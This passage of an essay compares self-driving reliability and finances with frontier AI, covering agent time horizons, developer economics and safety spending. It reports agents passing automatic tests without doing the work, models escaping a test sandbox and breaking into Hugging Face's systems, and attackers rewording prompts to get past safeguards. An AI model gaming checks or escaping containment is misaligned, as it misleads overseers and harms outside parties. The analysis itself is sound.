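Buyers who were misled but not injured have even less power. In October 2026 a federal appeals court stopped thousands of California Tesla owners from suing as a group because they could not show that they had all seen the same claim. The ruling did not decide whether the advertising was false, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the owners have asked the full court to reconsider. If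 each owner had lost $5,000 (an invented figure), few would find it worth suing alone, but 10,000 together would have a $50 million claim.

A safe company could also prove itself by promising to pay for every crash, which an unsafe company couldn't afford to do. Suppose a crash costs $1 million, and the safe company has one every 10 million miles while the unsafe company has one every million. Paying for every crash would cost the safe company 10 cents a mile and the unsafe company $1 a mile. If both earn 50 cents a mile before crash costs, only the safe company can promise to pay and still make money.

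Like any form of liability, this fails when a company is close to bankruptcy, and insurance helps only if the insurer can judge the failure rate. The signal is also weak for very rare disasters, since a careless company may operate for years before causing one.

Still, a company's actions at its own risk are a better guide to its confidence than its predictions. When Tesla runs a car without a driver, it can no longer share the blame for a crash with a driver. In October 2026 it was running driverless cars in only a handful of cities, mostly on slower roads, which suggests much less confidence than "everywhere on Earth".

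### The case for ambitious targets

Developers can reply that nobody would finance a safe robotaxi without ambitious targets. The firm that honestly forecasts eight years gets no money, so it can't pay for safety work. Waymo took 11 years to open a driverless service to the public, and its cars now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If an exaggerated date speeds up a technology that prevents injuries, the public may gain even if some investors lose. An ambitious target can also push engineers to work faster, and a company can postpone the launch if the car isn't ready.

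This is a reasonable defense of a bold forecast made to professional investors, who know that start-ups miss deadlines and can spread their money across several companies. It does not excuse telling drivers that a car can do more than it can, because a driver who believes that may stop watching the road.

Even with investors, the defense depends on the extra money going to a company that will spend it on safety. When investors can compare companies only by their promised dates, they fund whichever company promises the earliest one. That company then has two years' funding for eight years of work, and it is most likely to cut the safety work that won't show in the next demonstration.

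## Does frontier AI face the same reliability problem?

A frontier AI developer can start earning money much sooner than a robotaxi company, which has to raise money on promises until its cars can drive without a human driver. A chatbot or a coding agent (an AI system that does programming tasks by itself) is useful even while it still makes mistakes, as long as a person or an automatic test catches them.

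Suppose a job takes a worker an hour, and an AI system gets it right half the time at almost no cost. If the worker spends ten minutes checking each result and redoes the job when it is wrong, the average job takes 40 minutes. The system saves a third of the worker's time even though its reliability is far below 90%. But if checking takes 40 minutes, the average job takes 70 minutes, which is longer than doing it without the system.

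### When people can stop checking

If a check catches every mistake, it is worth doing until the failure rate falls below the cost of the check divided by the cost of a mistake. If a check costs $10 and a mistake costs $1,000, a customer can stop checking once the system is right 99% of the time. If a mistake costs $1 million, the system needs to be right 99.999% of the time.

The reliability that a customer needs therefore varies enormously from one use to another:

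| Use | Cost of a mistake | Who or what can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | A minute of editing | The sender, before sending it |
| Proving a theorem | Wasted computing time | A proof-checking program, almost perfectly |
| Writing code for a website | A few hours of repairs | Automatic tests and a reviewer, most of the time |
| Researching a business decision | Possibly a lot of money | An expert, but checking may take almost as long as doing the work |
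| Handling payments or customer records unsupervised | Lost money or leaked data | Often nobody until afterward |
| Setting drug doses or running part of a power grid unsupervised | Injury, death or a blackout | Possibly nobody in time |

Using AI to draft, prove theorems and write code is like driver assistance, while letting it work unsupervised in a hospital or on a power grid is like a robotaxi. Self-driving developers had little to sell between the two, so they had to gain several nines of reliability before they could earn money from the next product. AI has many uses in between, and each improvement in reliability makes a few more possible.

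### How reliable are the best systems?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the five averaged 86%.

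These figures overstate the error rate in ordinary use because the researchers picked questions that at least one model had failed. People also made mistakes, with individual testers getting 90.8% of the original questions right.

OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the best results. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes had been random, it would have been right on all 16 tries about 70% of the time. It managed this 92% of the time, because it made most of its mistakes on a small number of questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

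Repetition can fix many occasional mistakes. If a system is right 80% of the time and its tries are independent, the majority answer from five tries is right 94% of the time. But repetition doesn't help with a question the system always gets wrong, and asking another company's model may not help much either. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they made few mistakes on the other three variants.

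A developer can also make a model somewhat more reliable by letting it reason for longer, which adds to the cost of every answer. More reasoning raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the strict test from 55% to 97.5% in mathematics and algorithms, but only from 67% to 70% in vision. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of all the wrong answers.

Customers could check less of a model's work if it flagged uncertain answers, much as a robotaxi can call a remote assistant when it needs help. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. Even these warnings may not be much use if the models hedge about as often when they are right, which Kelly and colleagues didn't measure.

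Agents are much less reliable on whole jobs than the best models are on single questions, and their results vary widely by type of job. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents were succeeding at harder tasks more often, while people still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

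### From 50% to 99%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work alone, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

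*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now have a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

Few customers would leave a system unsupervised on a job that it gets wrong half the time. To estimate the horizon at higher success rates, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h).

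Setting this equal to 0.99 gives t = h × ln(1/0.99)/ln 2, or about 0.0145h. A 27-hour horizon at 50% success therefore shrinks to about 23 minutes at 99%. For the 99% horizon to reach 27 hours, the 50% horizon would have to become 69 times longer, which takes 6.1 doublings, or about 22 months at the current pace.

Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate implies that a model's horizon at 80% is 0.32 times as long as its horizon at 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for six models released between November 2025 and April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.10. The highest ratio among the six was 0.23, so all the models were less reliable on shorter tasks than a constant failure rate implies.

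Ord has since accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), that agents become less likely to fail in the next minute the further they get through a task. The formula becomes 2^(−(t/h)^k), where k is about 0.6 for AI agents and k = 1 would mean a constant failure rate. This predicts an 80% horizon 0.15 times as long as the 50% horizon, close to the average of 0.17 for Metavert's six models.

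The change makes a large difference to the estimates for a model with a 27-hour horizon:

| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task it completes 99% of the time | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Success rate on a one-hour task | 97.5% | 91% |
| Time until the 99% horizon reaches 27 hours | 22 months | 37 months |
| Time to gain each further nine on a task of fixed length | 12 months | 20 months |

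The waiting times assume that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and that k stays the same. So far, k has changed little as models have improved.

Even the revised 99% figure is very uncertain. METR's fitted curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as Ord's revised formula does, and the data aren't sufficient to tell which is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs 299 successes in a row, and METR's earlier suite had only 228 tasks of all lengths.

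Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A slight improvement in a model could therefore move its 99% horizon from two minutes to 30, but the next tenfold increase would be much harder.

Errors in the starting figure matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that METR's horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the dates by about four months. A slower trend would shift them far more. METR previously estimated a doubling time of seven months, and *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. A seven-month doubling time would lengthen the 22 months to 43 and the 37 months to 71.

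AI agents can sometimes cheat by passing an automatic test without doing the job, a problem that self-driving developers never had with their cars. According to Metavert, METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Customers who rely on automatic tests to catch mistakes can be misled in the same way.

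### Will agents gain nines faster than cars did?

Karpathy thinks each additional nine of reliability will take work for AI agents, as it did for self-driving cars. In his 2025 interview, he compared important software to driving because a single software mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

The opposing view is that general progress will shorten the time needed to reach high reliability. Tesla's engineers were trying to make one skill reliable, whereas a better general-purpose model improves thousands of skills at once, and its developer can spread the cost over all of them. On the strict test in Humanity's First Exam, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 16.6% of question groups, and GPT-6.2 Astra, about two months later, failed 7.6%.

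Forecasters have also had trouble keeping up. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR measured 27 hours in November, which is close to her original guess, but it used a harder set of tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

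These two views overlap, because if horizons double at a steady pace, each nine on a task of a given length takes the same time to gain as the last, which is what Karpathy means by a march of nines. His team at Tesla took 20 to 30 months per nine. The METR trend implies 12 months if the failure rate is constant, or 20 if it falls. At those rates, raising a one-hour task to 99.999% reliability would take three and a half to seven years.

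The main disagreement is about whether a trend in checkable tasks carries over to other work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it doesn't. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents had an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on the company's own research. He also found that this horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

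Some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make Naam's figures a poor measure of the agents' skill. If 15% of requests can't be carried out, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so a few impossible requests can make its horizon look very short. The agents would still be just as hard to leave unsupervised, unless they could recognize an impossible request and hand it back.

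Other evidence suggests that the trend is weaker outside checkable work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and developers can use those marks to train the next model.

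The case for fast progress is therefore strongest for work that a computer can check, but customers need reliability least there because the computer can catch the mistakes. Work that depends on judgment is expensive to check, and progress on it seems slower, so Karpathy's comparison with cars fits it better.

### Letting go in steps

A customer doesn't have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing. Suppose a state let an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, and loosened the supervision in three stages:

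1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. From there to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterward.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The state could also limit the system to a short list of topical treatments, much as a robotaxi company might start in a few suburbs with good weather. The limit would exclude many edge cases and make the remaining mistakes less harmful.

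The patient numbers roughly indicate how much reliability such a trial could demonstrate. If the physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 cases, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. After 500 cases without a mistake, that limit falls to 0.6%, a little better than two nines. That may be reliable enough for prescribing an acne cream. But if one in ten wrong prescriptions of a drug could be fatal, a 0.6% error rate would mean up to six deaths per 10,000 patients, and the state would need a much longer trial before it let physicians reduce their oversight.

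The weekly sample will soon reveal a sudden rise in common errors, but rare ones can continue for a long time. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and one in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, the physician will come across one about once a year.

Staged autonomy of this kind suits AI because the developer can earn money at every stage. A robotaxi with a safety driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, but an AI system that drafts prescriptions for a physician to approve can already save time. The risk is that a physician who has seen 400 correct prescriptions in a row will approve the next one after only a glance, just as drivers stop watching the road when their car rarely makes a mistake.

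### When a single failure is too many

Some failures would be so harmful that no developer could learn from them by trial and error. An AI system might help someone make a biological weapon, or an agent with access to a power grid might cause a long regional blackout. For risks like these, the comparison with self-driving cars may understate the reliability problem.

A robotaxi crash usually hurts a few people, and the developer can take the fleet off the road, find the cause and correct it before many more crashes happen. The first biological attack could kill thousands of people before anyone could make a correction. A robotaxi that can't handle a situation can also usually stop, but an agent halfway through rerouting electricity may do as much damage by stopping as by carrying on.

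AI systems also handle an enormous number of requests. If a model answered a billion a day (an illustrative figure), a failure that occurred once in a billion requests would happen about once a day. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in a billion, a developer would need about three billion test requests without a failure. Test requests are cheaper than test miles, so testing on this scale is more feasible than it sounds. But, as with simulated driving, the tests would cover only the dangers that somebody had thought of.

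Deliberate misuse makes those statistics even less reassuring. A car encounters a construction zone by chance, but a person who wants help with an attack can try thousands of wordings until one gets past an AI model's safeguards, then share it. A determined attacker might take a day to find a weakness that ordinary users would encounter once in a billion requests.

The comparison can also be too harsh. Most AI products can't cause a disaster, so a mistake in an email or a spreadsheet doesn't need this level of protection. A developer can also keep its most dangerous capabilities from the general public, or require a person to approve any action that is hard to reverse. These measures reduce the damage from mistakes even if the model is imperfect.

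Developers can also combine several imperfect safeguards. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous request in 100 and fail independently, together they would miss only one in a million. But they may not fail independently. The fact that 15 of 18 models failed the spatial puzzle shows that systems from different companies can share a weakness, and a safeguard built on a similar model might miss the same request as the model it protects.

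## How many frontier AI developers can survive

A frontier AI developer can sell its products early, so it avoids the long wait for revenue that put Argo AI out of business. It can still fail if the cost of keeping up with its rivals grows faster than its sales.

### What it costs to compete

Computing power is the biggest expense for frontier AI developers. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on it in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has been tripling every year.

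Training the finished model is a small part of a frontier developer's spending. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If we assume that a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. Developers spend much more on answering customers' requests and on experiments to find out what to train. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including $5 billion on research, and that the final training runs of released models accounted for a minority of the research spending.

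The experiments are a sunk cost, but much of a developer's other spending isn't. The cost of answering requests falls if customers leave, and a developer can rent out spare chips, whereas a robotaxi company can't rent out its old test miles. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, has agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

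Skilled staff are expensive too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. It had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, but a profit of $1.6 billion excluding stock-based pay and some charitable gifts. Those two items totaled about $2.3 billion, or more than $430,000 per employee in six months.

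### What they earn

Together, Anthropic and OpenAI raised their annual rate of sales from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*. The third quarter shows how far they are from the position of a self-driving developer:

| | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.8 billion | $1.8 billion profit (adjusted) |
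| OpenAI | $10 billion | $10.9 billion loss (adjusted) |
| Alphabet's Other Bets, including Waymo | $0.37 billion | $2.05 billion loss |

Anthropic's figures come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the company's IPO prospectus. OpenAI's come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026). The two companies' revenues aren't fully comparable. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*).

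Anthropic's net losses look much worse, at $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing notes that convert into shares. Its spending commitments are the bigger danger. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) says the company reported a total of more than $895 billion in November, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. Forlini had counted at most $567 billion a week earlier, so the total depends heavily on which contracts are included. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value. Its customers, by contrast, mostly pay for what they use, and many can leave at any time.

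If Anthropic's sales stopped growing at the third-quarter level of about $67 billion a year, it would be short by about $58 billion a year. Its computing commitments of $448 billion by the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year, and its other costs run at about $20 billion. It had $122 billion in cash before the flotation, which sold about $81 billion of shares. Together, these would cover the gap for roughly three and a half years without further borrowing. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson also concludes from Anthropic's case that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first constraint on frontier computing.

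OpenAI is more exposed, because at the third-quarter rate it loses $44 billion a year. It also has computing commitments of about $750 billion, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put its annual rate of sales at about $50 billion in late November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Its losses have fallen relative to its sales since 2025, when it had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on sales of $13.1 billion, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

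A self-driving developer ran out of money when its launch date slipped, but a frontier developer is more likely to run out because it has ordered computing power for customers who don't come. That could happen quickly. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, calculates that Anthropic's monthly sales barely grew between July and September, after more than doubling from the first quarter to the second.

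### Room for two, or for five?

The Cournot limit on the number of firms, √(S/F), also works with yearly sales for S and yearly fixed costs for F. Anthropic and OpenAI together sell about $107 billion a year. Suppose half of Anthropic's computing bill, or $20 billion a year, goes to research that any serious rival has to match. The formula then gives 2.3, so there is room for two firms. If a rival could keep up for $5 billion a year, there would be room for four.

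If Sutton is right, growing sales won't allow more developers to survive as long as research spending grows with sales, and so far it has. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on computing in the second quarter and 58% in the third, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*.

More than two developers are already at the frontier, so the formula is incomplete. It leaves out Google's sales and everyone else's, and it doesn't account for firms spending now to win a much larger market later. It also assumes that all developers want the same customers. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 36.6% of American internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and only 5.4% Claude. Yet Anthropic sold more than OpenAI in the third quarter, because it sells mainly to businesses.

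### Chips and rich parents

Even a developer with plenty of money may not be able to buy enough chips. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic's spending grows fourfold a year, so the leaders are probably taking a growing share of the supply. Latecomers also pay more. About $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter bill was for short-term capacity, which 钛媒体 reports cost much more than the same computing power under a multi-year contract. A start-up that can't commit to years of payments would have to buy most of its capacity on short-term contracts.

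Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, invest in it and buy its products. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies could put their own needs first. If chips stay scarce, a company that owns data centers could outlast a better developer that rents them.

Such companies can also afford to lose money for longer. Alphabet's operating profit in the third quarter was nearly four times OpenAI's loss, which should worry OpenAI's investors if survival depends on who can sustain losses longest. But GM and Apple could have afforded to continue with self-driving and didn't, so a rich parent company helps only as long as it is willing to keep funding the work. Google has a stronger reason to stay in AI than GM had to stay in robotaxis, because people may use a chatbot instead of its search engine.

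### Cheap followers

Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability than additional computing power. Newcomers who can copy those algorithms can skip the failed experiments that led to them, so a developer a year behind might need only a fraction of what the leader spent.

But the leaders use the better algorithms too, and may gain more from them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In his invented example, one method multiplies the efficiency of a small run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by four. A newcomer that copied this method would gain very little until it could pay for a large run. Kaplan himself calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

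The best evidence that followers can keep up comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each one, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

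Open models' lag behind the frontier shows no obvious trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles situations it wasn't prepared for, which reliability depends on.

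Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This limits what the leading developers can charge for all but their newest models, and they have so far avoided the limit by releasing new ones. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and its author still pays for them. It also finds that most users of open models choose the same few, so some open-model developers could be forced out of the market too.

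When customers can switch easily, new developers can enter the market more easily, but any developer's lead is less secure. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a slow third quarter partly because customers disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. The same customers could leave a newcomer just as fast. Switching may get harder, however. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* speculates that Anthropic could buy business software makers, build Claude into their products and block other models.

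### Who has left so far

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, the maker of a chatbot called Pi, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly for a license to its models. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion less than a year before. Reliability doesn't seem to have been the problem, since Pi worked well enough for casual conversation, where mistakes do little harm. But Inflection had no obvious way to earn enough to pay for its next model.

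Adept is a better candidate. It was building agents to operate office software, but in 2024 agents failed too often for customers to let them do much of that work unsupervised. That June, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its team. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have meant devoting a lot of its attention to raising money for its models. Its situation resembles that of Argo AI, which also needed several more nines of reliability and couldn't find investors to pay for them. OpenAI and Anthropic were no closer to reliable agents at the time, but they had other products to sell in the meantime.

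Character.AI let users talk to invented characters. In August 2024 Google hired its founders and licensed its technology, reportedly for $2.7 billion. The company then largely gave up training its own large models, so it was no longer a frontier developer when it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The bankruptcy followed lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December the company said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform. A fictional character that gets a fact wrong does little harm, so ordinary errors didn't ruin Character.AI. If the lawsuits did, the cause was a rare and terrible failure, more like the Uber and Cruise crashes than a missed launch date.

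xAI's merger with SpaceX gave it a rich parent, much as Amazon's purchase did for Zoox. None of these four cases shows that the cost of reliability alone removed a frontier developer, and only Adept's comes close. They fit a simpler explanation, in which a developer leaves when it can't pay for the next model and a larger company wants its staff. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI also left more gently than Argo AI did, because a buyer paid for their technology. Investors who expect to get some of their money back have less reason to fight to the end.

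There has been no shakeout among the leading developers. Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework for frontier AI in 2025. The number of developers at risk of leaving therefore depends on how close to the frontier a company must be to be counted.

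### Three ways the market could settle

The first possibility is that a few developers of general models supply nearly everyone. For that to happen, research spending has to keep producing improvements that customers will pay extra for, and those improvements have to carry over from one field to another. A hospital would then get a more reliable system by waiting for the next general model than by hiring a specialist in medical AI to improve the current one.

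The second is that many companies make models and specialists in each field make them reliable. Suppose the best model is right 98% of the time on some kind of legal work and a cheaper one is right 97% of the time. A specialist adds a check that catches nine mistakes in ten. With the check, the best model is right 99.8% of the time and the cheaper one 99.7%. The check cuts either model's failure rate tenfold, while choosing the better model cuts it by only a third. A law firm would therefore care much more about who did the checking than about who made the model.

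Open-weight models also suit these specialists because, after spending a year collecting evidence about one version, they can keep using it for as long as they like. The maker of a closed model can withdraw it, and the evidence then loses most of its value.

In the third structure, the market is concentrated only where mistakes are expensive. Suppose buyers in each of two fields will spend $10 billion over the life of the market. In the first field, a supplier needs $1 billion of trials, audits and insurance before it can sell anything, so there is room for three suppliers (√(10/1), rounded down). In the second, a supplier needs only $10 million to start, so there is room for 31. This structure is the closest of the three to the self-driving record, since robotaxi companies need evidence from hundreds of millions of miles of driving, while almost anyone can sell a dashboard camera.

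| Structure | Numbers that would favor it |
|---|---|
| A few general developers | Leaders' research spending grows at least as fast as their sales, and the open-weight lag on private tests grows past a year |
| Many model makers plus specialists | The lag on private tests falls below three months, the newest models lose their price premium, and specialists keep a growing share of what customers pay |
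| Concentration only in high-stakes fields | Medicine or power grids have two or three approved suppliers while drafting and coding have dozens, and approval costs a large share of a field's sales |

Current data suggest a mixture of these structures. Spending on computing has grown as fast as the first structure requires, but followers lag by only three or four months on public tests, which is too short for the leaders to exclude everyone else. The most important figure to track is the gap of eight to ten months on private tests, which suggests that followers have matched the leaders' scores more successfully than their reliability. The third structure could exist alongside either of the others. Which companies would occupy it depends on whether regulators approve a general model once for many uses or require each supplier to prove itself separately in each field.

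### Should regulators want fewer developers?

In the racing models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, danger is greater when there are more developers, which is a reason to accept concentration. A few survivors could also more easily make a deal to slow down. If each company has an independent 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two companies and 35% with ten.

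OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has already proposed such a deal, in which developers would adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan is eager to work on shared measures for this. But a deal among the leaders wouldn't bind the companies just behind them. If the leaders stopped and the followers kept going at the same pace, the best open-weight model would reach the leaders' level in about three months by Raschka's measure, or eight to ten months by the private tests. The followers might slow down if they had nobody to copy, but a pause by a small number of leaders would still gain only limited time.

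The main objection to concentration is that one supplier is a single point of failure. Suppose every developer has a 1% chance each year of a serious fault that makes its systems unusable. If one company supplies everybody, there is a 1% chance each year that everything stops. If ten companies have a tenth of the market each and their faults are independent, one of them will probably fail within a decade or so, but the other nine-tenths of the market will keep running. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the smaller failures are much easier to cope with.

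The same arithmetic favors fewer developers when a fault could harm everyone, as when a model helps someone release a dangerous virus. If one company has a 1% chance of causing such harm each year, ten such companies together have a nearly 10% chance. Both sides can therefore be right, because having more developers is safer when a failure harms only the developer's own customers but riskier when any one failure could be a catastrophe.

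Both calculations rest on assumptions that may be wrong. Having ten developers protects customers only if their systems fail independently, and models from different companies can share a weakness. The developers may also share suppliers. If all ten rented their chips from the same three cloud companies, an outage at one cloud company could stop several developers at once. A single developer, meanwhile, might not keep its risk at 1%, because with no rival to lose customers to, it would have less reason to fix the faults that customers notice.

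A regulator also needs to be able to punish the developers that survive. California could take Cruise's cars off the road because San Francisco still had Waymo, taxis and buses. If most hospitals and banks depended on one AI developer, suspending it could do more damage than the fault that prompted the suspension, and the developer would know that. The difficulty of suspending a dominant developer matters more than the risk of an outage, because suspensions hurt self-driving companies far more than fines did.

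Regulators don't have to decide how many firms there should be. They could let developers cooperate on safety limits but not on prices, and they could block deals that give one developer first claim on scarce chips. In high-stakes fields, they could require customers such as hospitals to keep a second supplier ready. Testing and updating the backup system would cost money, but a regulator could then suspend the first supplier without forcing its customers to close.

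## Safety spending among frontier AI developers

Outsiders know very little about how much AI developers spend on safety, although a regulator deciding whether to suspend a developer would want this information. No leading developer publishes an audited figure for the share of its staff or computing power that goes to safety, and the few public numbers are hard to interpret.

### What developers disclose

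In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their sandbox (a closed-off test environment) during a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to much more of its training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

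OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its total computing it now monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At that 20% rate, monitoring adds 2% to the computing bill if the monitored work takes up a tenth of the total, and 10% if it takes up half. OpenAI says it will not pass the cost on to customers.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team studying how to control AI smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount, and by then OpenAI had disbanded it. Even if a developer keeps such a promise, the promised amount becomes a smaller share of its computing power as the total grows. If the total triples every year, 20% of one year's total is less than 1% of the total three years later.

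The share of staff working on safety depends on which jobs count as safety work. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, of whom 250, or 5%, work in teams with "safety" in their name. Counting security engineers and everyone who trains models to refuse dangerous requests might bring the total to 1,000, or 20%. Both figures are defensible, so a comparison between two companies means little unless they use the same definition. In Gan's racing model, the 5% of computing power that goes to safety is assumed rather than measured.

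Delay is the easiest kind of safety investment to observe. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The pauses totaled about 25 days, roughly a quarter of the best closed models' lead over open-weight models in December. OpenAI probably lost less time than that, because other work continued.

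### Signs of less care

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

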